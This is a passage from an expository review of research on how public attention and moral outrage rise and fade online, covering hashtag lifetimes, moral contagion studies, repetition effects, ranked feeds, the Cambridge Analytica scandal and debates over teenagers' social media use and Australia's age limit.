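The best-known result is that hashtags that reached the hourly top 50 spent less time there each year, falling from an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 to about 14.1 in 2014, 13.3 in 2015 and 11.9 in 2016. The largest drop was between 2013 and 2014. Each average is the number of places in a year of hourly lists (50 × 24 × 365 = 438,000) divided by the number of different hashtags that filled them, which rose from 25,031 in 2013 to 36,703 in 2016. The hours need not be consecutive, so a hashtag that reached the top 50 for three hours on each of four days counts the same as one that stayed there for a single twelve-hour stretch.

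Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured how fast an item rose by dividing each day's increase by the previous day's total. A hashtag that goes from 1,000 uses to 4,000 in a day has a relative gain of 3. For falls, they divided the decrease by the new, lower total, so a drop from 4,000 to 1,000 is a relative loss of 3. These ratios let them compare a small platform with a large one, or 1880 with 1980. On Twitter, the curves they fitted to these changes imply a median daily change of about 15% in 2013 and about 38% in 2016. The top hashtags of 2016 therefore rose and fell faster than those of 2013, but their average peak popularity was about the same.

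Wikipedia and the physics papers were the exceptions. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest that people use both for knowledge, where novelty matters less than in news and entertainment. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they also say these systems may be changing too slowly for their data to show it.

### A model of topics competing for attention

To explain the pattern, they borrowed the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to describe species competing for the same food. Here the species are topics and the food is attention:

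$$\frac{dL_i}{dt} = r_p L_i\left(1 - \frac{r_c}{K}\int_{-\infty}^{t} e^{-\alpha(t-t')}L_i(t')\,dt' - c\sum_{j\neq i}L_j\right)$$

$L_i$ is the amount of content people are producing on topic $i$ at a given moment, and the left-hand side is how fast that amount is changing. The factor $r_p L_i$ in front of the bracket represents growth by imitation. People post about what others are posting about, so a topic grows in proportion to its size, at a production rate $r_p$.

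The integral in the bracket adds up everything people have already seen on the topic. Older content counts for less, because the audience forgets at a rate $\alpha$. The consumption rate $r_c$ is how fast people get through the content, and $K$ sets how much the audience can take before it tires. As the remembered total grows, the bracket shrinks and eventually turns negative, and the topic declines. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues call this effect "boringness". A topic can come back, since old content gradually drops out of the total.

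The last term, competition, is the total popularity of all the other topics multiplied by $c$, the strength of the competition. Attention is limited, so every other popular topic slows this one down, and when a topic fades it frees attention for the next.

The equation has an exact solution for a topic with no rivals ($c = 0$) and an audience that never forgets ($\alpha = 0$). If $K$ is 1,000 posts a day and both rates are 1 per day, the topic grows until people have seen 1,000 posts about it, when it peaks at 500 posts a day. Another 1,000 posts appear as it declines. If both rates are a third higher, the topic grows faster, but people tire of it after 750 posts instead of 1,000.

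| Days before or after the peak | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts a day, both rates at 1 | 500 | 393 | 210 | 90 | 35 |
| Posts a day, both rates a third higher | 500 | 330 | 121 | 35 | 10 |

The peak is the same in both rows. (The paper's printed formula for the peak gives a value four times too high, but this does not affect the argument.) The topic stays above half its peak for about 3.5 days at the slower rates and about 2.6 days at the faster rates, and the total falls from 2,000 posts to 1,500. If only production had risen by a third, the peak would have risen to 667 posts a day and the total would have stayed at 2,000. Peaks on Twitter did not rise, so Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues infer that production and consumption sped up together.

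They then simulated 300 topics, including the effects of competition and forgetting, and set both rates to the same value, $r$. Raising $r$ from 9 for 2013 to 12 for 2016 made topics rise and fall more steeply without changing the height of their peaks. No other change they tried did this. Making the audience more forgetful raised the peaks, while stronger competition or more topics lowered them.

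The model was tuned to the gains of 2016 and matches them closely. Its match to the losses and to earlier years is weaker. The simulation therefore shows that a faster flow of content would be enough to produce the pattern, but not that it did. The number of tweets carrying a top-50 hashtag doubled from about two million a week in late 2013 to four million by the end of 2016, which gives this explanation some separate support. But nobody measured $r$ directly, and changes in who used Twitter or in how the site displayed hashtags could have contributed.

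A larger gap is that the model leaves out outside events. In *Dynamical Classes of Collective Attention in Twitter*, Lehmann, Ramasco and colleagues (2011) studied peaks in hashtag use and concluded that outside events drove most of the popularity, while spreading from user to user played a minor role. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that most of their systems also respond to events and that a more realistic model would add random shocks. The omission matters a good deal for public alarm, because a scandal often returns when a court rules or someone else is hurt, whereas a topic in the model returns because people have forgotten it.

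### Why social media is only part of the explanation

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues see the hashtag result as part of a trend that began before Twitter. Turnover among common phrases in books was already rising between the late nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, and film takings were rising and falling more abruptly before Twitter existed. Their model has no term for a platform. It depends on how fast people produce and consume content, and they cite research that traces growing flows of communication back some 200 years. A University College Cork press statement, *Abundance of information narrows our collective attention span* (2019), describes the speed-up as "not intrinsic to social media". Social media can still be a cause, since it adds a great deal of content and delivers it quickly. These records do not show whether angry posts travel further than others.

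Headlines about the study tended to say that people's attention spans were shrinking, but Sune Lehmann, one of the team, says that it does not deal with individuals' attention spans. A population can switch subjects faster while each person reads for as long as before, because different people arrive and leave. The study has no category for outrage. Its hashtags include whatever was popular, and its other records cover songs, cars and Hollywood films, so the shorter runs of popularity apply to entertainment at least as much as to scandal.

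### A hashtag is not an issue

A hashtag usually belongs to one event or phrase, while an issue such as police violence or online safety can produce thousands of hashtags over many years. Individual hashtags can fade faster even while attention to the issue grows. This happened on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo* (2020) reports that the average time a COVID hashtag spent on the site's hot-search list fell quickly between 22 January and 18 February 2020, towards about 5.7 hours. The list had a limited number of places, and new COVID hashtags were rapidly replacing older ones. The shorter lifetimes alone would have wrongly suggested that the Chinese public was losing interest in the virus, which dominated discussion in those weeks.

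A measure of attention to an issue needs to record more than the length of one burst. *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (Rushing, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties. *Persistence* is how evenly activity spreads over the whole period, *recency* is how much of it falls near the end, and *re-emergence* is a return after a silent interval. The paper illustrates persistence with two invented topics that each attract 63 units of engagement over six periods. One gets all 63 in the first period, and the other gets about ten in every period. Their totals and averages are the same, but the persistence score, a kind of geometric mean that empty periods lower, is 1.0 for the first topic and 10.5 for the second.

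The researchers tried the method on YouTube videos, grouped by quarter of publication. Videos of the Harlem Shake, a dance craze, came in one short burst followed by almost nothing. Videos about the Super Bowl halftime show returned almost every year. Looking only at the month after each game would have made the halftime show seem as short-lived as the Harlem Shake.

The most detailed evidence on a political issue comes from the Black Lives Matter movement. In *Say Their Names*, Wu, Gallagher and colleagues (2021) counted how often Twitter users named each of 3,737 Black people, nearly all of whom had died in encounters with American police. For most names that got any attention, mentions peaked within a week of the death. Attention to the movement as a whole came in bursts of roughly one to two weeks. There was one in late 2014 after the deaths of Michael Brown, Eric Garner and Tamir Rice,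 and there were others in July 2015 and July 2016. By far the largest followed George Floyd's murder in May 2020.

Each burst renewed attention to people whom Twitter users had stopped mentioning. During the 2020 burst, 186 names appeared more often than in the month before, compared with 81 in 2014. Of the 186, 72% had received no measurable attention in the previous month. The number rose partly because by 2020 there were more victims to remember, and activists had spent years urging people to say their names. In the thirty days after the 2014 burst, less than a tenth of the extra attention to past victims remained, compared with about two-thirds after the 2020 burst. Thirty days is short, but enough to show that two bursts of similar length can have quite different aftermaths.

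The revival also reached only some of the names. About 70% never became common enough on any day for the researchers to measure, so an issue can keep drawing attention for years while most individual cases go unnoticed.

Repeated peaks of attention are common among well-known issues. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) looked for months in which attention to nine prominent American issues, including abortion, rose well above its trend. It found 48 peaks in news coverage (about five per issue) and 40 in Google searches (between four and five per issue). Because the issues were chosen from prominent ones, the sample was unlikely to include any that flared once and vanished, so it is weak evidence of how often an average issue comes back. Revivals look more like the norm for the issues in this sample, whereas Downs expected them to be occasional.

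### Attention to AI

Public interest in ChatGPT has so far behaved more like interest in an issue than in a craze. In the YouTube sample, Rushing and colleagues found ChatGPT videos active in 86% of quarters over about three and a half years, compared with 22% for the Harlem Shake over a much longer period. The sample has at most 50 videos per search term, and YouTube does not reveal when people watched or commented. The figures therefore show that successful videos kept appearing, but not how many people were watching at any given time.

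*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Over that period, questions about basic use and predictions about what AI would do next became rarer, while posts about privacy became more common. Posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist or becoming attached to it became more common from May 2024, when OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. Among posts that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", the share that discussed psychological effects on people rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025, although fewer posts used those words by then.

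Dai and colleagues call the overall pattern "domestication", meaning that a strange technology becomes ordinary. As in the tech panic cycle, the early excitement wore off. But a worry that had hardly existed at the start grew as people got used to the product, and familiarity may have contributed to it, since people confide in something they use every day. New events also set off bursts of posts within the longer trend. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum received about five times its usual number of posts, and at least 30% of the complaints about the new model involved emotional reliance on the old one. These figures do not measure public opinion, because Reddit users are younger, more male and better educated than the public, and people who post in a ChatGPT forum are more interested in ChatGPT than most.

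AI researchers' interest in a topic rises slowly and drops suddenly. *Paper Espresso* (2026), a study of trends in AI papers, reports that the median research topic takes eight months to peak and loses half of its prominence within the following month. Twitter hashtags, by contrast, fall about as fast as they rise. The months it takes to write a paper may explain the slow rise, but not the sudden fall. New topics kept appearing, as many as 408 in a month, so here too individual topics faded while the field as a whole did not shrink.

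Scandals about AI are harder to track. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms, with news reports attached to each incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns against using the number of reports to measure outrage, because it does not reliably show how much coverage an incident received. People submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media cover, nearly all from English-language reports. The database also favours incidents that are surprising or controversial enough to make the news. Harms that nobody has yet investigated or clearly described are likely to be missing, and researchers cannot use the database to measure when attention to a missing harm peaked.

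## Experiments on how moral outrage spreads and wears off

Psychologists have studied anger, which counts of posts and searches don't measure, by analysing the wording of posts and by asking people in experiments how wrong they think something is. They have found that social media rewards people for expressing moral outrage and shows angry posts to more readers, but that a reader who repeatedly sees the same wrongdoing gets slightly less angry about it.

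### Moral-emotional words

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words from two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words. A word that appeared in both, such as "hate", counted as moral-emotional. They estimated how the number of retweets changed with each extra word of a given kind, controlling for factors such as the author's number of followers.

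Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets on gun control, 17% more on same-sex marriage and 24% more on climate change, an average of 20%. The increases compound, so a tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets would be expected to get 12 with one such word and about 17 with three. Purely moral words made little or no difference, and purely emotional words were associated with smaller increases on only two of the three topics. Brady and colleagues called the pattern *moral contagion*.

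The dictionaries include positive as well as negative words, though people often cite this result as proof that outrage spreads. On same-sex marriage, where most of the tweets were supportive, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with nearly twice as many retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer. On climate change, negative words were associated with more retweets than positive ones. Sad language was associated with less sharing on all three topics.

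Moral-emotional tweets about guns and climate change also spread more among people on the author's own political side than among their opponents, so an outcry that seems national to one side may have barely reached the other.

### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reran the analysis on the original data and got the same results. They then applied the method to six other collections totalling 380,471 tweets. Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of them, the tweets about COVID-19 and the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The COVID-19 association disappeared when they added the original study's controls. In the tweets about #MeToo, the campaign against sexual harassment, each moral-emotional word was associated with 9% less sharing.

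Burton and colleagues next counted the letters X, Y and Z. Tweets with more of these letters spread further in four of the six collections, and in five of the six, the letters predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did on their own. The letters presumably don't make people share a tweet, so they may be correlated with something else that does, and the same may be true of moral-emotional words. The researchers also ran dozens of defensible versions of the analysis on the three largest collections, varying the controls and the number of extremely popular tweets they left out. Moral-emotional words had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect, depending on these choices.

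Some of the new collections were poorly suited to testing for the effect. Four lacked the information needed for the original controls, and the one about the 2016 election contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it had no ordinary tweets for comparison. Burton and colleagues accept that moral contagion may well exist, but they object to inferring it from correlations in huge, messy datasets.

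Brady's team replied with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025). They repeated the original study on 849,266 new posts, with a preregistered plan, and found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering about 4.8 million posts, and estimated 13% more sharing per word, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 20%.

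The pooled effect is about a third smaller than the original and is unlikely to be due to chance. Pooling does not rule out a hidden cause, however, because a cause present in every dataset is still present when they are combined. Experiments are better suited to that. Brady and Van Bavel's *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,498 people, in which adding moral-emotional language to a political message made people more willing to share it. The experiments measured what people said they would share, which is easier to change than what they do share.

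The effect probably also depends on who is blamed. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025), a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals for a controversy. The effect weakened and sometimes reversed when the subject was how institutions govern. Differences like this might explain some of the inconsistency among Burton's six collections, though nobody has tested that.

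### Likes and shares as rewards

Moral contagion concerns which posts spread. In 2021 Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues instead examined how the response to a post affects its author, using two studies of real tweets and two experiments. The British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* summarises their paper.

The tweet studies covered 7,331 users and 12.7 million tweets. Users were more likely to express outrage after their earlier outraged posts got more likes and shares, as one would expect if the feedback worked as a reward. They also adjusted to the level of outrage that was normal in their networks. Feedback had less effect on users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, than on users in politically moderate ones.

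These studies observed people as they reacted to the news. A shocking event can bring a user many likes on Monday and give her good reason to be angry again on Tuesday, even if the likes had no influence on her. The two experiments, with 240 participants, avoided this problem by using an artificial social network in which the researchers controlled the feedback. Participants again learned to express outrage when it earned approval. This is good evidence that likes can teach outrage, but the experiments are too small and artificial to show how much of the anger on a real platform comes from this kind of learning.

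Learning from feedback might also help explain why people stop expressing outrage. A user who posts about last month's scandal will presumably get fewer likes than one who posts about today's, and so has less reason to continue. This is a plausible extension of the theory, but neither the tweet analysis nor the experiments tested it.

### What ranked feeds put in front of people

A ranking algorithm chooses which posts users see, usually by predicting which ones they will click, share, reply to or linger over. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured how this ranking affects the tone of a feed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and, for comparison, the ten latest tweets from the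 accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). They also expressed more sadness and anxiety, but these differences were about half as large as the overall difference in anger. The algorithm's tweets made readers angrier too, by 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.37 for political tweets. An earlier audit by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, also found that the feed favoured emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

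There is some evidence that the algorithm forces outrage on people who do not want it. Participants wanted to see the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what each participant said they wanted to see. The new ranking contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility was in attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. This suggests that people will choose some outrage on reflection, provided that it is aimed at their opponents.

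Replying to a post to object to it may also bring more posts like it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) found that the feed on X (formerly Twitter) amplified engaging posts that clashed with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. A possible reason is that Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm counts those replies as engagement and shows them more such posts. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation experimentally.

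Neither study changed anyone's feed. Experiments that did have found smaller effects than the audits might suggest, at least on what people do and think afterwards. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others that moved posts hostile to the other party lower in people's Twitter feeds. People liked and shared posts as much as before. They also cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that measured people's dislike of the other party between two weeks and three months after it began, and found that the ranking algorithms made no significant difference. An algorithm can therefore make a feed angrier without detectably changing how much its readers dislike the other party months later. One experiment cannot rule out slower effects, such as writers learning over several years to produce the posts that the algorithm promotes.

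Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study*, describes eight studies in which a post's virality made social threats seem greater and led people to express more outrage. Readers treat the number of shares as a sign of how large the danger is, which helps explain why outrage in a moral panic can be out of proportion to the threat.

Neuroscience News's *Moral Outrage Goes Viral, But Doesn't Drive Action Online* (2025) describes an analysis of more than a million posts linked to online petitions, in which outrage helped posts spread but did not lead people to act.

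### The moral repetition effect

When a story goes viral, the same person is likely to see it several times. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments, with 3,301 people, on how such repetition affects moral judgement. Participants read descriptions of wrongs, including business misconduct, sharing fake news and everyday bad behaviour, and later rated them alongside wrongs they had not read about before. They judged the familiar ones less unethical and less deserving of punishment. In the two experiments that used headlines about companies, the difference was about 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

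The effect seems to come from emotion. Repetition made the descriptions less upsetting, and people who were less upset judged less harshly. When Effron told participants to rely on reason instead of emotion, the effect disappeared.

Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, sent headlines to people's phones during their daily lives, because reading a list of misdeeds several times in one sitting is very different from following the news. For 15 days, 607 American adults received five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing and earned a few cents for rating how interesting each one was. Eight of the headlines were false, including one about a flight attendant who slapped a crying baby, and each of these arrived one, three, seven or fifteen times. On the sixteenth day, participants rated these eight headlines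 and eight new ones.

Participants rated the repeated wrongs 79.40 out of 100 for unethicality on average, and the new ones 80.85. The gap of about 1.4 points is very small, half the size of the one in the comparable laboratory experiments, but it lasted at least a day amid the distractions of ordinary life. Participants were also about 2 points less angry at the repeated wrongs. The repeated wrongs seemed less unusual too, which may have made them seem slightly more acceptable.

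More repetition softened judgments further, but by less and less. The fitted relationship is

$$U = 80.8 - 0.8\ln n$$

where $U$ is the average unethicality rating and $n$ is the number of times a person has seen the headline, including the final rating. Every doubling of $n$ takes off about 0.55 points. Someone who has seen a headline 16 times rates the wrong at about 78.6, and the tenth encounter alone accounts for less than a tenth of a point. Effron's earlier work had found a drop between the first and second readings but no clear difference between the second and sixth, probably because the later changes were too small for that experiment to detect.

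Repetition also made the false headlines slightly more believable. Their average truth rating rose from 47 to 51 out of 100, while people became slightly less bothered by the events in the headlines.

Other researchers have confirmed the basic effect for fake news. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (2025) used a larger and more recent set of false headlines and again found that people condemned a falsehood less after repeated exposure. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the research plan before the researchers collected their data.

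### Hearing it from many people

The text messages repeated only a headline. In a real scandal, a reader who sees the tenth mention of a story can also infer that many people care about it, which might make the offence seem more serious. Effron and Brady (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested whether this effect could offset the loss of feeling. They ran five preregistered experiments with 3,939 people. The repeated reports came from three different news outlets or three different social media users.

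Repetition still softened people's moral judgments when the headlines came from several sources. The supplement by Effron and Brady describes one experiment in which 1,003 British participants rated familiar wrongs 1.9 points lower than new ones, although each headline came from a different outlet. In another, 807 participants saw identical headlines from different users and rated the familiar wrongs 3.1 points lower, as large a drop as in Effron's original experiments. The average effect across the experiments was smaller than in the original ones, as the theory predicts, but the difference was only just statistically significant by the usual test.

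In the last of the main experiments, participants were told that each repeated wrongdoing had drawn over a million negative reactions, which made its infamy clear. Repetition still dulled their feelings, but it no longer made their judgments milder. Large online scandals create roughly the same conditions, so a reader may go on condemning a company because everyone else does, while feeling less about it each time the story reappears.

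### How much of the fading this explains

Repetition weakens outrage far too little to explain how quickly online attention collapses. News coverage of a disaster returns to normal in about ten days. Seeing a headline sixteen times lowers readers' ratings of how wrong the act is by about 2 points out of 100, and they still consider it very wrong. Most people who stop posting about a scandal have probably not changed their minds about it. They more likely stop because newer topics compete for their attention or because they lose an audience that rewards their anger.

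The experiments are also weaker evidence about a run of similar scandals than they first appear, because Effron and his colleagues repeated the same wrongdoing. Desensitisation could plausibly make the tenth data leak or offensive chatbot less upsetting than the first. In the text-message experiment, people who had just read about corporate misconduct five times a day for 15 days still gave new cases almost 81 out of 100. But that rating doesn't show whether they had become numb to misconduct in general, because everyone in the experiment had received the messages. General numbing would have lowered the ratings of new and repeated wrongs alike, so comparing the two would not reveal it. A proper test would need a second group that had spent those 15 days reading about something else.

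A scandal can also add to what people know. After a tenth data leak, readers may conclude that the first nine were not accidents, and they could become more willing to support a law even as each new report upsets them less. Effron's finding that the effect disappears when people judge by reason fits this possibility, but he asked about individual misdeeds, not laws.

These experiments also don't show how long a society stays concerned. The longest test of repetition ran for 16 days, and its participants rated how bad particular acts were. They weren't asked whether companies in general worried them, or whether they would still want action a year later.

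## Facebook after Cambridge Analytica, and later age limits for social media

A scandal at a large company can last for years, and users, regulators and investors leave records of their responses. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 is especially useful for studying whether outrage fades because many angry people publicly promised to leave Facebook, and the company reported every quarter how many people still used it.

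### The scandal and #DeleteFacebook

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential campaign. It got its Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, whose personality quiz app was installed by about 270,000 Facebook users. At the time, Facebook also allowed apps to collect data about their users' friends, so Kogan gathered information from up to 87 million accounts, nearly all belonging to people who had not installed the app. The Guardian reported part of this in December 2015, but attention soon faded. On 17 March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times published the account of a former employee, Christopher Wylie, and it became a worldwide scandal.

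#DeleteFacebook trended for several days, according to *Global Reactions to the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2019). Brian Acton, who had sold WhatsApp to Facebook, joined the call. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before Congress for two days in April, and Cambridge Analytica closed in May.

Pew Research Center surveyed American adults about ten weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, for *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018). Of the Facebook users, 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, 26% had deleted the app from their phones, and 54% had changed their privacy settings. Among users under 30, 44% had deleted the app.

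Those figures are weak evidence that users left Facebook in protest. The questions covered twelve months, more than nine of them before the scandal. In 2013, 61% of Facebook users had already told Pew that they had at some point taken a break of several weeks. As Rappler pointed out at the time, the survey also did not show how many people had quit entirely.

Facebook's count of daily users is a better guide to that. In the second quarter of 2018, the first full quarter after the Cambridge Analytica story, Facebook lost 3 million daily users in Europe, VentureBeat reported. Observers mostly blamed the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's new privacy law, which had taken effect in May. In the United States and Canada, home to most of the people whose data Kogan had collected, monthly users stayed at 241 million, according to TechSpot's *Facebook stock falls 24 percent following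 report of slow user growth* (2018). The share price fell because both revenue and growth disappointed investors.

At the end of 2018 Facebook had 1.52 billion daily users, 9% more than a year earlier. Most of the growth came from India, Indonesia and the Philippines, but the United States and Canada also gained a million users after three flat quarters (Abril, 2019). By June 2019 Facebook had 1.59 billion daily users worldwide (Meta, 2019). Annual growth had slowed to 8%, from 11% a year earlier, though it would probably have slowed anyway for a service of that size.

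If the quarter of American users who deleted the app had also stopped visiting, the North American count would have fallen by tens of millions. Some of them presumably used the website instead, and Facebook also counted anyone who opened its Messenger app as a daily user. The count therefore wouldn't show whether people used Facebook less, but it does rule out a mass departure.

### The fine

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated for about a year and announced a $5 billion penalty in July 2019, sixteen months after the hashtag. The FTC (2019) described it as the largest any company had paid for violating consumers' privacy, almost 20 times the previous record. It was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, or roughly one month's advertising income.

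The FTC could impose a fine of that size because Facebook had already promised, in a 2012 settlement, not to mislead users about their privacy. According to the FTC, Facebook broke that promise by sharing users' data with apps their friends had installed, even when the users had chosen the strictest sharing settings. To stop this sharing, users also had to find a separate page of app settings. The FTC alleged that some of the sharing continued until at least June 2018, so some of the people who told Pew they had changed their settings may have gained less protection than they thought.

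The settlement also included a 20-year order that required Facebook to create a privacy committee on its board, whose members Zuckerberg could not dismiss, and to review the privacy risks of every new product. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter and could face criminal penalties for false statements. The commissioners approved the deal by three votes to two.

In June 2018, California also passed a consumer privacy law that cites Cambridge Analytica among its reasons. In December 2022, Meta agreed to pay $725 million to settle a class action by users. The online protest ended within days and had no visible effect on the number of users, but the scandal led to rules that will operate for years, as the comic-book campaign did.

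### Why people stayed

A person who leaves Facebook loses contact with people who remain, and in March 2018 users could not tell how many of their friends would leave too. Other services offered little help. Facebook owned Instagram and WhatsApp, and in October 2018 Google announced that it was closing its social network, Google+, after a data exposure there.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists asked roughly 2,700 American Facebook users in autumn 2018 how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The economists then paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate. These people gained about an hour a day, spent more time with friends and family, and reported being slightly happier. Most of them went back to Facebook afterwards, but several weeks later the group was still using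 it about a fifth less than the comparison group, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit.

Some people spend money or time on products they wish did not exist. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses such products in *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law*. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), by Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists, estimates how American students value TikTok. The students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month while other students stayed on it, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave.

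For this reason, Facebook's stable user numbers do not show that people had stopped being angry, or had never meant it. Quitting while others stay is much harder than posting a hashtag. The daily count would have included users who were still angry in 2019 as well as those who had forgotten the affair. The students' answers may also explain why some campaigners went from asking individuals to quit to asking governments to remove a whole age group at once.

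### Alarm about teenagers, from 2021

Public alarm about social media and teenagers' mental health has lasted much longer, partly because new events have kept renewing it. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge argued in *The Atlantic* that smartphones had caused a sudden decline in American teenagers' mental health that began around 2012. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. On one slide, Facebook's researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure referred to girls who already had such issues, and Facebook replied that more girls thought Instagram helped than hurt with most of the other problems in the survey. Facebook still paused its plans for an Instagram for children within two weeks, and Haugen testified in the Senate in October.

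More than forty American states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing its products to hook children. In March 2024 Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, published *The Anxious Generation*, which became a bestseller. He argued that between 2010 and 2015 children went from playing together to spending much of their time on phones, and that this caused an international rise in anxiety and depression, especially among girls. He proposed banning phones in schools, giving children more unsupervised play, and keeping them off smartphones until high school and off social media until 16. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said he took up the idea of an age limit after his wife read the book and told him to do something.

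### The dispute over effect sizes

Whether this alarm is out of proportion depends partly on how much harm social media does, which psychologists have argued about for years. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in thousands of defensible ways and examined the full range of results. Digital technology use was associated with slightly lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being between teenagers. Regularly eating potatoes was almost as negatively associated with well-being.

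Twenge, Haidt and their colleagues objected that "digital technology" included television and computers as well as social media, and that averaging boys with girls obscured the group most at risk. They also thought that controlling for factors such as a teenager's relationship with her parents hid part of the harm, because social media might damage that relationship. In 2022 they applied the same method to social media alone and found a much stronger link with poor mental health among girls. Haidt puts the correlation for girls at roughly 0.15 to 0.20.

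The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, and a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to 4%. Suppose researchers divide teenagers into heavier and lighter users, and into a happier and an unhappier half. If use and happiness were unrelated, 50% of the heavier users would be in the unhappier half. If both measures follow a bell curve, that share would be about 52% with a correlation of 0.06 and about 56% with 0.20. Both links are modest for a typical teenager. Haidt replies that averages hide the extremes, and cites a British study in which 14-year-old girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about three times as likely to be depressed as those who spent none.

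Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, disputes what these correlations mean. In a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book, she argued that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently, and that the evidence does not show that social media caused an epidemic of mental illness. She pointed to other causes of distress, including poverty, violence and discrimination. Some of the recorded rise in the United States may also reflect more screening of teenage girls for depression and changes in how hospitals record self-harm. Haidt answers that none of these explanations fits the similar timing in several countries.

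Experiments could settle the direction of cause, but researchers disagree about the results. Psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect close to zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed very short experiments, in which people may feel worse because they miss their phones, with longer ones that tend to show some benefit. They also point out that these experiments take one person off social media while their friends stay on it. If the harm comes from what happens to a whole group of friends, such experiments could miss most of it.

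In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. That fairly summarises the evidence on averages, but a minority could still be seriously harmed. The sceptics are also less opposed to regulation than people often assume. Odgers supports stricter moderation and designing platforms with users' ages in mind, but expects age bans to fail or backfire. Orben found in a 2022 study that heavier social media use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, such as 11 to 13 for girls.

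### Australia's age limit

Australia's parliament passed an age limit for social media on 29 November 2024, while psychologists still disagreed about its effects. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, must take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, and parents cannot consent on a child's behalf. The law set fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies. Children and parents face no penalty, and messaging services such as WhatsApp are exempt.

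The Australian government announced in January 2026 that platforms had deactivated more than 4.7 million accounts, as 柳 (2026) reports in *社媒禁令1年了，澳大利亚孩子放下手机了吗？*. Meta removed 1,536,000 accounts in the ban's first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Because one child can hold several accounts and open new ones, these totals are a poor measure of how many children left.

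The best official evidence comes from *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Researchers surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and about three months afterwards. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can watch YouTube without an account or borrow someone else's.

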